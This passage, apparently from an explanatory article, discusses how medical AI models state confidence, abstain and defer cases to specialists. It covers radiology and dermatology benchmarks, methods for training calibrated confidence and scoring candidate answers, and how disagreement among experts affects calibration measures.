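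With only 200 cases, chance also affects the scores. If a model gives most of its answers with high confidence, its score has a standard error of roughly 100 to 130 points on the published scale. The radiologists' lead of 231 points is larger than that, but the order of models with similar scores could easily be due to chance.

### Why three different models led

Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score among the models, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists. Muse Spark 1.1 led on a third measure, the handover index, which combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it answers, and how well it refers uncertain cases to a specialist.

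Three invented models show how this can happen. Each takes the 200 cases and states a confidence of 4 whenever it answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy over all cases | Score (maximum 800) | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 160 | 40% |
| E | 105 | 35 | 60 | 52.5% | 280 | 25% |
| F | 70 | 10 | 120 | 35% | 240 | 12.5% |

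D is the most accurate because a guess can raise accuracy and never lowers it. Suppose E gives the same answers as D but abstains on 60 cases, of which D gets only 15 right. Dropping them costs E some accuracy and gains it 120 points. F abstains on 60 more, of which E gets 35 right. That lowers F's score, because those answers were right slightly more often than wrong. But a specialist who is right on more than 58% of these cases would do better than E, and the patients would then be better off with F. As in a cascade, the best choice depends on who receives the deferred cases. (RadLE's handover index also counts coverage, so it would not necessarily rank F first.)

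The real models differed in similar ways. The Decoder notes that Meta had recently cut Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false statements by nearly half, because the model declined to answer more often. Grok 4.5, by contrast, gave more correct answers than its predecessor but also stated more falsehoods confidently. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine behaved most like D. They attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence, so the medical models had not learned from their training when to abstain. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more.

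RadLE probably makes models look more overconfident than they would on everyday scans. The first version was deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, and Datta describes the new cases as also really tough. A model that is calibrated over all scans can still be badly overconfident on the hardest scans, as model B was on its hard half.

The lab plans to add new models as they appear. Some successors of the models it tested already have scores on a different test, Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which lets models escalate a patient. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, differences too small to rank them. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, lower than the score for escalating every patient. The cases and scoring differ from RadLE's, so these results do not show whether the newer models would overtake the radiologists on RadLE.

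### Stated confidence that hardly varies

A model can only hand over the right cases if its confidence varies with their difficulty. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested this with photographs people had taken of their own skin. The study used three low- to mid-priced models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model gave up to three diagnoses per case and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had already done the same for all 318 cases in this part of the study.

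The models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. Dolphin and Knowles measured a case's difficulty by how confident the dermatologists were. The correlation between the dermatologists' confidence and the model's was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that referred every case in which the model's confidence was below 4 would therefore refer few cases, and these would be hardly more difficult than the rest. If it referred every case below 5, it would refer most cases and still not pick out the hard ones.

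The models were also overconfident. Of the diagnoses that Gemini rated 5, 67% were also listed by at least one of the three dermatologists, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Higher ratings did go with more agreement. This is consistent with the flat ratings because the comparison pools first, second and third diagnoses, and a model naturally rates its first diagnosis higher than its third. The ratings can therefore help rank the diagnoses within a case without showing which cases are hard.

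Treating a rating of 5 as 100% may exaggerate the overconfidence, since a 5 need not mean certainty, whether it comes from a doctor or a model. But under any conversion, the ratings hardly vary, so they are of little use for finding cases that are hard for dermatologists or for the model. These cases may differ, and a deferral rule needs to find the ones that are hard for the model. It is less clear that stronger models' ratings are also this flat, because Dolphin and Knowles left out the flagship models to save money.

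### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Just how sure are you?* with two small open-weight models, MedGemma (4 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion). They trained the models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images from the OmniMedVQA collection.

The researchers made four versions of each question, with the image either intact or replaced by a black rectangle, and with the wrong options either original or swapped for others and reshuffled. The model answered each version ten times. The share of right answers, a, became the target for its stated confidence, c. In simplified form, training minimises

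λ(c − a)² + (1 − λ)(c − 0.5)² + α[(c − c′) − (a − a′)]² + β · (change in the model's answers)

The first term is a Brier score. The second pulls confidence towards 50%, because the researchers found that it otherwise collapsed to the extremes. In the third term, c′ and a′ belong to another version of the same question. If a model is right nine times out of ten with the image and four times out of ten without it, its confidence should drop by 0.5 when the image is removed. The last term keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

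The table shows MedGemma's results before and after training. The other two question sets played no part in the training.

| Question set | Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Original | 70.5 | 14.6 | 0.628 | 0.219 |
| | Trained | 80.5 | 18.4 | 0.926 | 0.111 |
| PMC-VQA | Original | 45.5 | 44.5 | 0.533 | 0.445 |
| | Trained | 46.3 | 9.7 | 0.640 | 0.243 |
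| MedXpertQA | Original | 23.8 | 65.6 | 0.486 | 0.617 |
| | Trained | 23.4 | 18.4 | 0.514 | 0.257 |

On OmniMedVQA, discrimination became excellent but calibration got slightly worse. The trained model's confidence averaged 72% on right answers and 32% on wrong ones, or about 64% overall, well below its accuracy of 80.5%. The pull towards 50% is a likely cause of this underconfidence. With λ set to 0.2, as it was for MedGemma, the first two terms alone are smallest at c = 0.2a + 0.4, which always lies between 40% and 60%. The third term let confidence spread out, and without it AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.736.

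The large improvements in ECE on the other two sets came mostly from lower confidence overall. A model that stated 50% for every answer would have an ECE of 3.7% on PMC-VQA and a Brier score of 0.25 on any set. The trained model barely beat that Brier score on PMC-VQA and did slightly worse on MedXpertQA. Some discrimination carried over to PMC-VQA, where AUROC rose to 0.640 (0.703 with Qwen2-VL), but on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, AUROC stayed at chance for every method and both models.

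Much of the improvement in discrimination depended on training with the same kind of question used in testing. MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA was 0.926 when Senoglu and colleagues trained it on OmniMedVQA, but 0.728 when they trained it on PMC-VQA. ConfTuner, a competing method that also trains stated confidence with a Brier score but without the altered questions, did worse on new data too. With Qwen2-VL, its ECE was 6.8% on OmniMedVQA, 22.9% on PMC-VQA and 36.0% on MedXpertQA, compared with 13.6%, 5.8% and 31.4% for the new method.

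The researchers also simulated an assistant that makes a recommendation only when its confidence is at least 6 out of 10. On OmniMedVQA, the trained MedGemma made about 74 recommendations per 100 patients, and only 3 were wrong. On MedXpertQA, wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. That would spare doctors a lot of bad advice, but the AUROC was 0.514, so the remaining recommendations were hardly more likely to be right than those the model withheld.

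### Scoring every candidate answer

A stated confidence is more text that the model writes after its answer. Some recent models instead compute a score for each answer in a given list and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, as an image classifier does, without writing any text. *MedJev* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model that can read images.

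The input contains the images, the question and all the candidate answers, with a marker after each answer and one more at the end. The first 23 of Qwen's 32 layers process this input once. A small final component then compares the activations at the end marker with those at each answer's marker to produce the scores. For one question about an ankle image, MedJev gave the right answer a probability of 75%. The original Qwen had written a sentence naming the bones of the forearm, and MedJev gave that answer 6%.

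MedJev averaged 69.1% accuracy over four question sets, compared with 61.1% for Qwen, and took an average of 113 milliseconds per case, compared with 685 for Qwen. The accuracy comparison favours MedJev, because MedJev had trained on 174,360 examples from the same four sets, while Qwen was used as released.

MedJev gives every candidate a probability, so a clinic could let it decide the cases in which the highest probability is above a threshold and send the rest to a doctor. The clinic could set that threshold from the error rate it tolerates only if the probabilities were calibrated, which higher accuracy does not guarantee. MedJev was right on about 62% of the 36,286 test cases, most of them from PMC-VQA, so if it were calibrated, its average confidence on them would also be about 62%.

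The test questions came from the same four sets as the training examples, so even good calibration on them would not show that the probabilities are reliable on other data. Results for OmniMed-Jev, a similar model that its developers designed for calibrated confidence, give reason for caution. It was right on 95.0% of children's chest X-rays when Zhang and colleagues tested it for pneumonia detection, but on only 32.9% of PMC-VQA's four-option questions, where guessing gives about 25%. To be calibrated on both sets, its average confidence would have had to be more than 60 points lower on the second.

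MedJev's answers also depend on the order of the options. After reordering, it lost 9.4% of its right answers on PMC-VQA and 13.1% on MedThinkVQA, a set of cases with several images each. Average accuracy over the four sets fell by only one point, because some wrong answers became right. An engineer could run the model with several orders and defer the cases in which the answer changes.

Two features of the design limit what the probabilities mean. In the sets that ask for one diagnosis from a fixed list, training gave every diagnosis the same total weight, however rare it was, so the probabilities may need correcting for how common each disease is. The same was true of the mammography model calibrated on a set in which half the cases were cancers. The probabilities of the listed answers also add up to 100% even if the right diagnosis is not among them. This cannot happen in a multiple-choice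 test that always lists the right answer, but it could when a patient uploads a scan without a list of possible diagnoses.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Every ECE in this section depends on someone's decision about which answers are right. Dolphin and Knowles examined how much that decision matters by comparing each of three dermatologists with the other two on 78 of their cases. A dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the top choice of the other two combined 28.6% of the time and appeared on at least one of their lists 58.1% of the time. Gemini's figures were 29.1% and 55.1%. A dermatologist who always stated 58% confidence would therefore be calibrated if appearing on either list counted as correct, but overconfident by 29 points if the diagnosis had to match the combined top choice.

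These 78 cases were harder than average, and some of the disagreement is only about names. The data set has four categories for fungal infections that differ only in their place on the body, so a model that recognises the infection but picks the wrong category is marked wrong. The overconfidence results counted an answer as correct if it matched any of three dermatologists. This was the most lenient definition, and a stricter one would have made all three models look worse.

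Whether a model's confidence is calibrated also depends on the size of the panel whose majority diagnosis counts as correct. Suppose 60% of dermatologists would diagnose eczema from a certain photograph and 40% would diagnose psoriasis. One dermatologist chosen at random says eczema 60% of the time, the majority of three says so 65% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always does. A confidence of 60%, 65% or nearly 100% could therefore be calibrated, depending on the panel. None of these need equal the probability that the patient has eczema, and only a test or the later course of the illness can reveal whether the patient has it.

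Because the dermatology data include every dermatologist's diagnoses, a developer could fit a temperature to individual opinions instead of majority votes, as Tao and colleagues recommend. Telling a patient that 60% of dermatologists would diagnose eczema is useful because it shows that a second opinion might well differ. But calibration to opinions cannot correct a mistake that most experts share. If dermatologists usually mistake a rare disease for eczema, a model calibrated to their opinions will also misdiagnose it with high confidence.

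Scoring rules like RadLE's are especially sensitive to how graders treat nearly right answers. The first RadLE evidently gave half points for some answers, since one run of Gemini scored 29.5 out of 50. RadLE 2.0 multiplies confidence by 1 if the grader marks the diagnosis correct and by -1 if not, so for a nearly right diagnosis with a confidence of 4, the grader's decision can change the score by 8 points.

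Cortico had to revise its answer key, whose old labels disagreed with the reference on 37 of 142 decided cases, about a quarter. The new labels come from rules that each cite a source, and cases the rules cannot settle are set aside. In a second round of blind review, on 250 new cases, the rules agreed with the reviewers' classification 96.6% of the time. Setting cases aside makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many of the cases where a model should be least confident.
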